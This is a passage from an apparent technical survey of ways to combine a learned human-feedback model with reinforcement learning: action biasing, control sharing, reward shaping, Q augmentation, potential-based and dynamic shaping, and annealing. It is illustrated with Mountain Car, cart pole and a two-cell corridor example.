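| Extra action | much worse with the typical model, better with the best one | not better |
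| Extra feature | worse | not better |

With the typical trainer's model, the first four techniques in the table beat both baselines on both measures. With the best trainer's model, the TAMER agent was harder to beat because it performed well from the first episode. All four techniques still earned more reward than that agent in the last 100 episodes, but only action biasing and control sharing earned more over the whole run.

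The gain at the end of the run is more surprising than the gain at the start, since one might expect guidance to speed up learning without improving final performance. Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) ten more times for 1,000 episodes to see whether it would catch up. Over the last 100 episodes, it averaged −102.8 with optimistic initial values and −98.8 with pessimistic ones. Almost all the pessimistic techniques that had outperformed SARSA(λ) after 500 episodes still had better results than these. The optimistic version of SARSA(λ) was by then the weaker of the two, so it was a strong baseline for total reward but a less demanding one for late performance.

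Some of the failures have plausible explanations. The extra feature has a single weight for the whole task, so one update changes the agent's estimates for every state and action, and temporal-difference methods often learn poorly with such features. Until the agent has learned where the advice is good, the extra action only lets it follow the trainer everywhere or nowhere, which may be why the quality of the trainer made such a difference. The state potential had little effect, which Knox and Stone take as a sign that feedback carries information about which action is better in a given state but not about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not need information about states.

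Knox and Stone noticed two patterns. Techniques that altered SARSA(λ)'s model at the start did badly, possibly because the tuned settings no longer suited it. Techniques that gently pushed the agent towards the trainer's choices, then gradually reduced that influence, did well. The experiment cannot separate these patterns, because the techniques that altered the model at the start (the extra feature, initialisation and the extra action) also had no fading weight.

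### Why optimistic starting values work against the trainer

Optimistic values help SARSA(λ) when it learns alone because every action turns out worse than its estimate. After trying an action, the agent lowers that action's estimate, so it tries the others and explores the hills thoroughly.

With a trainer, the same process makes good advice look bad. Suppose the feedback model rates accelerating to the right highest in some state, and all three actions start with a Q-value of 0. The agent accelerates to the right, receives a reward of −1 and lowers its estimate for that action, to −0.1 if the step size is 0.1. The two actions that the trainer dislikes are still at 0, so they now have higher Q-values. The gap widens each time the agent follows the advice, since the true value of the favoured action may be around −100. The agent can find out that the other actions are worse only by taking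 them, which the feedback model was supposed to make unnecessary.

With pessimistic initial values, the estimates for untried actions stay at about −120. If the action favoured by the feedback model leads to the goal in 100 steps, its estimate rises towards −100, above the others. By the time the influence weight has faded, Q alone ranks that action first. If the feedback model gives poor advice and following it takes 200 steps, the estimate falls below −120 and the agent tries the other actions.

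The starting value therefore separates good advice from bad, so a designer needs a rough idea of what a good return is before setting the value. The sign of the rewards also matters. In the corridor, no return is negative, so 0 is already a pessimistic starting value.

Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone over 500 episodes with either set of starting values, so they helped even when those values were badly chosen. In the last 100 episodes, reward shaping was the only technique that consistently beat SARSA(λ) with optimistic starting values.

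### Cart pole and the size of the influence weight

In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) retested the four successful techniques with new code and added a second task. Their 2012 paper on simultaneous learning includes the same experiments. These experiments are sequential, meaning the person finishes training before the agent starts to learn from environment reward.

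The new task was cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it and receives a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays close to upright. One of the researchers trained the feedback model, a nearest-neighbour model. Each run lasted 150 episodes. The researchers chose settings for SARSA(λ) that gave up some performance for stability, partly because an agent that balances the pole too well never finishes a run.

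To count as a full success, a technique had to meet four criteria:

- more reward over the whole run than SARSA(λ) alone
- more reward at the end of the run than SARSA(λ) alone
- more reward over the whole run than the TAMER agent
- more reward at the end of the run than the TAMER agent

The end of the run means the last 10 episodes in Mountain Car and the last 5 in cart pole. All runs used pessimistic starting values.

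Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria on both tasks. Q augmentation also met all four on cart pole, but did significantly worse there than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference to SARSA(λ)'s performance on cart pole, even with the best weight Knox and Stone tried. On Mountain Car, Q augmentation and reward shaping beat SARSA(λ) on both measures but beat the TAMER agents only at the end of the run.

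That last result, "no difference" at the best weight, could mean that every weight large enough to affect learning made performance worse. A weight close to zero leaves SARSA(λ) almost unchanged, so the best result from a wide enough range of weights can hardly fall far below that of SARSA(λ) alone.

A designer with a new task does not know the best weight in advance, but the 2010 results covered only the best setting. Knox and Stone therefore compared the techniques over a wide range of β. They looked at how badly each technique did at its worst weight, how wide its range of helpful weights was, and whether any single weight worked on both tasks. The ranking was the same as before. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

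The weights are not comparable across techniques. For a later experiment, Knox and Stone chose weights near the upper end of the effective range. For action biasing these were 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on cart pole, and for control sharing they were 2 and 1. Under action biasing, β converts approval into units of return. The feedback models' predictions ranged from about −2 to 2, so a weight of 100 can make two actions differ by 400, while the estimates in Q start at around −120. An agent with that weight begins, in effect, as a TAMER agent. If the designer multiplied every environment reward by ten, β would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

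Control sharing avoids this problem because its weight is a probability. A value of 2 gives the feedback model no more control than a value of 1, and only delays when SARSA(λ) starts choosing some of the actions. This makes the weight easier to set without knowing the scale of the rewards, but control sharing ignores how strongly the trainer preferred one action to another.

### Guiding choices or altering values

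Knox and Stone conclude from these results that a technique generally does better the more directly it guides the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the update to Q. Q augmentation, which does both, came out in the middle. They advise influencing action selection while "leaving the action-value model's update unmolested".

They found the weakness of reward shaping striking because other researchers had mostly recommended it for combining human feedback with reinforcement learning. The word "reward" may have led those researchers to put both signals in the same place. People use reward shaping to steer exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by changing the agent's estimates of how valuable its actions are. Action biasing and control sharing steer exploration directly and let the agent learn from the real reward.

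Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, give a more specific account of the difference. An agent trained with reward shaping learns the sum of two returns:

Q(s, a) = expected discounted environment reward + β × expected discounted approval

Both terms use the task's discount factor, which was 1 in their version of Mountain Car. If the discount factor for approval is 0 instead, as in TAMER, the second term becomes βĤ(s, a), and choosing the action with the highest sum is the same as action biasing. The two techniques are the ends of a scale that runs from counting all future approval to counting none.

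Their experiment fits this account. In 120 sessions, two of the researchers trained agents for ten episodes each while SARSA(λ) was also learning. Agents with action biasing improved quickly and earned more than SARSA(λ) alone. Agents with reward shaping improved at first, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues argue that the harm appeared late because the agent needs time to pass predicted approval back from state to state. The weight probably contributed, because it could reach 10 for reward shaping. At that weight, a predicted approval of 0.1 cancels the penalty for a time step, so the agent gains little by finishing sooner.

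The discounting account does not explain why Q augmentation did worse than action biasing, because Q augmentation changes the update but, at least in a table, does not add up future approval. The learned Q values may come to cancel out the feedback model in the states the agent visits most, so the model gradually stops guiding the agent there. With action biasing, the model keeps influencing the agent's choices until the designer's schedule reduces its weight. Q augmentation was also the only one of the four techniques with a constant weight, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of changing the update.

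The claim that guided agents learn accurate values also needs qualifying for SARSA, whose estimates reflect the feedback model's choices just as they reflect random exploration. If control sharing gives half of the choices to a feedback model learned from the trainer who mistakes the goal for a hazard, the agent turns back in cell 2 half the time, and Q(1, right) settles at about 0.76 instead of 0.9. The estimate rises back toward 0.9 as the feedback model's share of the choices falls. Q-learning would learn 0.9 throughout, because its update assumes the best next action whatever the agent does.

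### Heuristics and reused policies

Both successful techniques resemble methods in which the guidance need not come from a trainer. Action biasing chooses actions by the same rule as heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which adds a heuristic function, a rough guide to which actions are promising, to the action values when it makes a choice. Action biasing uses Ĥ as the heuristic function. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2012), in *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning*, give convergence results and an upper limit on the error in the value estimates for this class of algorithms, and extend the approach to SARSA(λ).

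Control sharing is equivalent to a strategy that Fernández and Veloso designed for agents that have already solved a related task (*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*). With some probability the agent follows its old policy, and otherwise it follows the one it is learning. Fernández and Veloso require a learner that can learn about one policy while following another, such as Q-learning. SARSA(λ) cannot do this, but control sharing still worked with it, presumably because the feedback model chooses fewer of the actions over time and the value estimates adjust to the agent's own policy.

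Their experiment also shows that a bad guide can harm learning. A simulated robot had to find a goal in an office with several rooms, and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. When the robot reused a policy for a different goal in the same room, its average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and levelled off at about 0.2. When it reused policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. The old policy had full control at the start of every episode and lost 5 per cent of its share at each step, so the robot kept setting off in the wrong direction. In Knox and Stone's version, the share falls from one episode to the next, so a bad guide eventually loses its influence.

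### Other learners and less reliable trainers

The evidence for Knox and Stone's rule comes from three feedback models, two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The later Mountain Car runs used the same recorded training sessions as the 2010 runs, so they mainly confirm that the result still holds after the code was rewritten. Cart pole was the only new test. Both tasks give the same reward at almost every step, and neither resembles a game in which some moves are immediately fatal.

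In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues compared three of the techniques on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Their learner was Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks the uncertainty of each action value, and a program gave the feedback in place of a human trainer. The scores below measure total reward over 300 episodes, where 0 means no better than the learner without feedback. "Perfect" feedback came after every action and was always right. "Moderate" feedback came half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time.

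| Technique | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Action biasing performed best of the three in these four conditions and in four others with rarer or less consistent feedback, although some of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Reward shaping was close behind, which does not fit the idea that altering the update causes the damage. However, reward shaping still had its usual weakness, in that Frogger agents could get stuck in endless loops if an approval was worth more than 1. The researchers therefore had to keep the value at 1 in Frogger, while they used 100 in Pac-Man.

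Control sharing, which had matched action biasing in Knox and Stone's sweep, came last every time and did worse than no feedback at all in three of the eight conditions. The way Griffith and colleagues set its influence probably explains much of this. They stored feedback separately for each state and action. Every label raised the influence weight by 1, and the weight then shrank by only 0.001 per time step, so a single wrong label could give the trainer full control of a choice. Because control sharing leaves each choice entirely to either the trainer's feedback or Q, an inflated weight hurts it more than a technique in which Q still affects the choice.

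The same settings did not work on a larger task. In a version of Frogger with more than 33,000 states, all three techniques had a negligible effect because their influence faded long before the learner converged. Griffith and colleagues conclude that the designer would have to find new settings by hand for each size of task. A range of good weights found on Mountain Car and cart pole is therefore of limited use for choosing weights on other tasks.

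In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested all four techniques with ordinary Q-learning. When a simulated trainer on cart pole advised at every step but was right only half the time, which is no better than chance with two actions, control sharing never converged and the other three techniques did far worse than Q-learning alone. When the trainer was right 51 per cent of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that the techniques that guide action choice are better only if the trainer makes few mistakes.

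This is weaker evidence against TAMER+RL than it first appears, because the agents tested applied each piece of advice directly instead of fitting a feedback model. With advice worth 10 or −10 and correct 51 per cent of the time, the better action earns an average bonus of only 0.2. Reward shaping can learn from that small advantage because Q averages the bonus over many visits. Without a model, action biasing and control sharing follow the trainer's most recent advice. A feedback model averages its labels before the agent acts on them, so it would give action biasing some of the same protection against wrong advice.

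When Yu and colleagues raised the value of each piece of advice from 10 to 100, even a few mistakes badly damaged the performance of both reward shaping and Q augmentation, because each mistake made a large change to the rewards or Q-values.

Ten volunteers also trained agents in the same two games, with five runs each. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing generally did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation, as Knox and Stone's rule predicts. In cart pole, all four techniques did only slightly better than Q-learning without a trainer. Yu and colleagues think this game was too demanding for people to judge accurately.

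## What can be added without changing the optimal policy

Adding predicted approval to the reward can change which behaviour is optimal, even when the trainer's advice is right in every state. In the corridor, reward shaping with a constant weight made the agent turn back just before the goal to collect more praise. If Ĥ is 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left in both cells, and the agent adds wĤ to the environment reward, repeatedly turning back and returning is worth about 4.74w from cell 2, while finishing is worth 1 + w. The loop therefore becomes optimal once w exceeds about 0.27. A higher discount factor lowers this threshold, to about 0.02 at 0.99. Without discounting, any positive weight makes the loop optimal.

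In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever because, as in the corridor, it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away.

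### Differences of potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied the missing charge. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this shaping reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If potential is like height on a map, the agent gains reward when it climbs and loses it again when it descends, so it cannot gain net reward by going in circles.

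To see why the optimal policy survives, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N. Arriving at s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) to the return. Leaving it subtracts Φ(s₁) one step later, which after discounting is also γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every state between the first and the last, which leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The term −Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect the choice of action. If the episode never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Every action value in a state s then falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

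The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and prefers the goal with zero reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but this moves the problem to the states just before the end, because their potentials then don't cancel.

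Even with a single goal, an agent in the corridor would do better never to reach it if the goal's potential were below about −1.11. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the state the agent is in also needs a potential of 0 for that step, though Grześ points out that it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary to guarantee an unchanged optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the task. For any added reward that is not a difference of potentials, there are transition probabilities and an environment reward for which the addition leads to a suboptimal policy. In a particular task, other additions may do no harm. For example, adding 0.1Ĥ in the corridor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although 0.1Ĥ is not a difference of potentials. But the designer can confirm this only by working out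 the values that the agent is supposed to learn.

### The highest approval in each state

The simplest way to turn a feedback model into a potential is to let Φ(s) be the highest value of Ĥ over the actions in state s. In the corridor, both cells then have a potential of 1 and the goal has a potential of 0.

| Cell and action | Environment reward | Shaping reward | Optimal value with shaping | Optimal value without |
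| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, left | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1, right | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2, left | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 2, right | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent no longer gains by repeating the loop, and moving right in cell 2 is still worth 0.19 more than moving left. But the shaping reward also no longer guides the agent. In cell 1 it is the same for both moves, even though the trainer praised only one of them.

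Knox and Stone's state potential, which had little effect in Mountain Car, is this technique without discounting. Knox and Stone blamed the content of the feedback for the weak result, but the corridor shows that the construction also discards the feedback's comparison between actions. When the maximum varies between states, it may vary only because the trainer pressed the keys more often in some places. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that Knox and Stone's version was myopic, because it used the approval predicted at each state without adding the approval that would follow. The Mountain Car result is therefore poor evidence against potentials in general.

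The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is 0.9 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2. With these potentials, the reward for moving right becomes 0 in both cells, and the reward for moving left becomes −0.09 in cell 1 and −0.19 in cell 2. The agent immediately receives a penalty equal to the long-run return each mistake loses. Designers don't have these values in advance, but a rough substitute can help. Slides for a course at Brown University (2024) use cart pole as an example. If the only penalty is for dropping the pole, all other states look equally good to the agent at first. With a potential that falls as the pole tilts, the agent soon learns that tipping is bad.

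### Potentials and starting values

An agent can get the same effect without any shaping reward. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that keep their action values in a table. One starts from values Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the environment reward, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After the same first step, the first agent's temporal-difference error is

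r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

and the second agent's is

r + γ[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction this continues as long as the agents have the same experiences. The second agent's values stay higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Any rule that depends only on the differences between action values, such as ε-greedy exploration, therefore makes the same choices for both agents. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning and extends it to SARSA and to algorithms that spread errors over recent steps, such as SARSA(λ).

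In the corridor, the potential of 1 in both cells therefore has the same effect as starting every action value at 1, which is at least as high as any true value. This is the optimistic start that made good advice look bad in Mountain Car. It encourages the agent to try everything but does not favor moving right.

Even an ideal potential can fail to speed up learning if the agent's action values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the optimal state values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose action values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When the values start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times, before the best one stands out. When they start too low, a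 poor action can look good because the agent tried it first. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) likewise attributes any gain in speed under ε-greedy exploration to how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potentials.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. This shifts the ordinary rewards to suit the starting values without changing the order of the states. But the potential must still be 0 at the end of an episode, so a large constant makes every ending, including the goal, look either attractive or bad.

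### Potentials for actions

A potential that depends on the action as well as the state can preserve the comparison between left and right. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced this extension. In its look-ahead form, the shaping reward also depends on the agent's next action, a′:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

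The terms cancel as before, but the one left over is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses. With Φ equal to Ĥ, the corridor gives these numbers:

| Cell and action | Potential | Learned value | Learned value plus potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1, right | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
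| 2, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that left out the final addition would move left in both cells.

Q augmentation turns out to be look-ahead advice with Φ = βĤ. Rearranging its temporal-difference error gives

[r + γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first bracket is the environment reward plus the look-ahead shaping reward. Q augmentation also chooses actions by Q + βĤ, which adds the potential back. This preserves the original optimal policy when the table is finite, the weight is constant and the feedback model is fixed.

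The link with starting values carries over. Call the sum of the two terms S = Q + βĤ. Since βĤ never changes, each update changes S by

α[r + γS(s′, a′) − S(s, a)]

which is the ordinary SARSA rule. An agent that uses Q augmentation and starts with Q at 0 is therefore the same agent as plain SARSA with starting values of βĤ. In the corridor, with β = 1, both start with 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left, and walk straight to the goal.

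An agent may fail to find the optimal policy even when the added feedback leaves that policy unchanged. In the example where the trainer mistakes the goal for a hazard, the sum in cell 2 starts at 1 for moving left and 0 for moving right. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value will walk back and forth between the cells. The values in this loop shrink towards 0 because no reward arrives, but they never drop below the 0 for moving right, so the agent never tries the goal. It needs random exploration to overcome the trainer's mistake.

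When Q is represented with features instead of a table, the match with starting values is exact only if those features can also reproduce Ĥ. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone could fit the starting values to Ĥ only approximately, which may partly explain why initialisation did worse than Q augmentation there. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful to an agent with a restricted representation of a continuous task, because the potential can be any function of the state.

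With Q augmentation, reducing β after the agent has learned is risky. If β drops suddenly from 1 to 0, the agent relies only on the learned values in the table above and turns away from the goal in cell 2. It has to relearn the part of each value that Ĥ had been supplying. Knox and Stone's constant weight avoids the problem, and so does action biasing, in which Q never learns to offset the feedback model.

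### Potentials that change during learning

A fading weight is one way for a potential to change during learning. Another is for the trainer to go on giving feedback while the agent learns from environment reward, so that Ĥ itself keeps moving. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing state potential is safe if the agent uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

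F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Suppose the potential of cell 2 is 1 when the agent arrives and rises to 3 before it leaves. The agent must subtract 1 on leaving, because that is the amount it received on arrival. If it subtracted 3, it would lose 2 for a reason unrelated to the task. When the agent subtracts the amount it received, the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s, t), which is the same for every action.

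The potential does not have to stop changing for the agent to converge. Other researchers had argued that the shaping reward must converge first, but Devlin and Kudenko tested their own theorem with random potentials that never stopped changing. They also showed that a changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of starting values, because those values are fixed before learning and cannot reflect later changes.

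The theorem compares the returns from whole sequences of actions, but a learner compares estimates it stored at different times. If the agent last updated its estimate for moving left when the potential was 1, and for moving right when it was 3, the two estimates contain different offsets. Devlin and Kudenko accept that changes in potential can reorder the actions for a while, and argue that this affects only exploration. How long the reordering lasts depends on how quickly the potential changes compared with how quickly the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still describes the relation between the two speeds as unresolved. Agents that replay stored rewards also have old potentials in their data.

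A changing potential can also come from the agent instead of a trainer. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They prove convergence when the values are stored in a table and η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.05 with γ = 0.9 and 0.005 with γ = 0.99. On 40 Atari games, however, the non-zero values they tried ran from 0.5 to 10, and about 2 did best overall. The method sped up learning in those tests, but with values of η far outside the range that the proof covers for any usual discount factor.

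### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Trainers do not think in terms of potentials, and their encouragement can cancel out when it is used directly as one. Harutyunyan and colleagues imagine an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and there is no discounting, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. In the corridor, using Ĥ as the potential gives a slightly worse result. The approved move from cell 1 to cell 2 earns −0.1, while moving left in cell 1 earns 0.9 if the agent then moves right.

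In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which was meant to let the expert specify the extra reward directly. Call this advice R†(s, a). While the agent learns Q from the environment reward and the shaping reward, it learns a second table, Φ, by the same kind of update but with −R† as its reward. When Φ has converged, it satisfies on average

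Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward has the potential-based form and equals the expert's advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if Φ starts at 0, the agent does not need to add anything back when it chooses an action.

Their experimental results looked good. In a 20 by 20 grid, the expert encouraged every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that added this advice directly to the reward got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop, while the DPBA agent learned faster than an agent without advice. On cart pole, the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps, out of a possible 10,000, that agents balanced the pole over 100 episodes.

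| Shaping | Discount factor tuned for each method | Discount factor 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Advice added to the reward | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Advice used directly as a potential | 3,963 | 66 |
| Tilt of the pole used as a potential | 8,292 | 2,118 |
| DPBA | 9,181 | 5,228 |

However, Harutyunyan and colleagues note that an agent stuck in a rewarding loop may still do well at cart pole, since the task is to keep going for as long as possible.

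The two properties claimed for DPBA are hard to reconcile. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice, the agent is learning from the same total reward as one that adds the advice directly, and that agent can get stuck in a loop. Working out the converged values in the corridor, for an agent that moves right after its first action and receives Ĥ as advice, shows the conflict:

| Cell and action | Φ | Learned value | Learned value plus Φ |
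| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, left | −1.71 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| 1, right | −1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2, left | −1.71 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| 2, right | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In cell 2, turning back has the highest learned value. Adding the current Φ to the learned values restores the true values, but adding Φ's starting value of 0 changes nothing.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found this error in the proof. Harutyunyan and colleagues had derived the leftover term for a sequence beginning at time 0, obtained −Φ₀(s, a), and applied it to every state and action. The term should use the potential at the time of the visit, Φₜ(s, a), so Φ₀ is correct only for the first action the agent ever takes. This distinction does not affect Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, because their potential is the same for every action in a state.

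Behboudian and colleagues checked the argument on a grid of four cells. Reaching the goal earned 1 and every other move 0, while a bad expert gave 1 for each move away from the goal. They used a discount factor of 0.3 and averaged 50 runs. A policy-invariant method should eventually recover from this advice, but DPBA never reached the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. Adding back the current Φ fixed the problem. The problem had not appeared in the original experiments because those used only helpful advice, and Behboudian and colleagues obtained the same gains when they repeated those experiments.

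Unexpectedly, when the expert on the small grid encouraged moves towards the goal, the corrected agent found the optimal policy more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to timing. Φ learns from the advice with its sign reversed, so praise makes Φ more and more negative. The shaping rewards already stored in Q reflect earlier, less negative values of Φ, but the agent adds the latest and most negative value when it chooses an action.

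The first few updates in the corridor show the effect. Suppose both tables start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The agent moves right from cell 1 and the expert approves. The shaping reward is still 0, so Q does not change, but Φ falls to −0.1. The next time the agent is in cell 1, the total is −0.1 for moving right and 0 for moving left, so a single approval has made the approved action look worse. In cell 2, the first success raises Q to 0.1 and lowers Φ to −0.1, for a total of 0. After three successes the total is about 0.03, compared with 0.27 for an agent without advice.

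The totals approach the true values as the tables converge, so the damage is temporary. But the correction works against the advice early in learning, when advice is supposed to help most. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of action with a weight that falls to zero.

### Correcting the added reward only where it misleads

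With potentials, the designer preserves the optimal policy by making the total added reward independent of the agent's actions, or by adding the difference back. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this requirement is stricter than necessary. Their counterexample adds a second copy of the environment reward. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even though the total added reward depends on the agent's actions. This is consistent with the 1999 necessity result, which concerns additions that a designer fixes without knowing the task and treats multiplying the reward by a positive constant as a separate case.

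Two conditions are enough. All actions that are optimal for the environment reward must have the same total value after the addition, and every other action must have a lower one. The method of Forbes and colleagues, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), changes the added reward only where it would break one of these conditions. For an action that is suboptimal in the original task, the correction is

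min(0, V(s) − Q(s, a) + Vᴵ(s) − γVᴵ(s′) − F − ε)

where V and Q are the optimal values for the environment reward, F is the added reward and ε is a tiny positive number. Vᴵ is the largest return in added reward that the agent can collect while behaving optimally for the environment reward. A similar formula raises the added reward for an optimal action that would otherwise fall behind.

In the corridor loop with w = 1, an agent that moves right throughout collects added reward worth 1.9 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. For turning back in cell 2, the formula gives 1 − 0.81 + 1 − 1.71 − 0 = −0.52, minus ε. This lowers the total for turning back from 2.52 to just under 2, the value of moving right. The other three entries need no correction, so the agent keeps the trainer's praise for moving right in both cells, which a state potential would have erased.

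The calculation requires the optimal values, and an agent that had them would not need a trainer. The practical version instead uses estimates for the agent's current policy, from one critic (a learned value function) for the environment reward and another for the added reward. The proof then assumes that training ends only in a stable policy, meaning that the agent does not settle on an action if another looks at least as good before the switch and strictly better after it. It also assumes that the critics are accurate. If the added-reward critic estimated the value of cell 1 as 1 instead of 1.9, the formula above would not correct for turning back in cell 2, and the loop would remain.

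Forbes and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent can play for a long time before it scores. The added reward was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Because critics are least reliable early in training, one version of ADOPS phased the corrections in gradually. It scored significantly better than the bonus alone (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). All three versions of ADOPS significantly outperformed policy invariant explicit shaping, whose scores dropped as its bonus faded towards zero halfway through training.

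The methods that converted the bonus into a difference of potentials did worse than the uncorrected bonus. One of them subtracted the whole bonus on the last step of the episode. To cancel a bonus after discounting, the amount subtracted must grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty reached about 10¹⁹, and the agent learned to stand still. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties but still scored significantly below the uncorrected bonus.

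This result comes from one game, and the added reward did not come from a person. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent sees more of the game, whereas a feedback model that has stopped learning predicts the same approval each time the agent repeats a loop. ADOPS would therefore depend on its critics for as long as the feedback model's output remained in the reward.

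## Reducing the influence over time

Designers can avoid potentials and corrections by reducing the feedback model's weight, β, to zero. The agent then chooses by its own action values, and the trainer's mistakes no longer affect its choices. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone reduced the weight gradually, or annealed it, by cutting it 2 per cent after each episode. At that rate the weight halves every 34 episodes, so even a starting weight of 100 would have fallen to about 0.03 by the last 100 of their 500 episodes. Action biasing's good performance in those last episodes must therefore have come almost entirely from the values the agent had learned with the trainer's help.

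### What annealing guarantees

A fixed potential keeps the original optimal policies optimal throughout training, while annealing only guarantees that the agent will recover them eventually, so Bahrpeyma puts the two guarantees in separate classes. The guarantee for annealing requires the weight to reach zero, or at least become too small to change any choice. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, since it cannot correct an estimate it never updates, and the underlying algorithm must be able to find the optimal policy without a trainer. SARSA(λ) with approximate values, as in Mountain Car, has no general guarantee of finding the optimal policy, so there annealing only returns the agent to whatever SARSA(λ) can achieve by itself.

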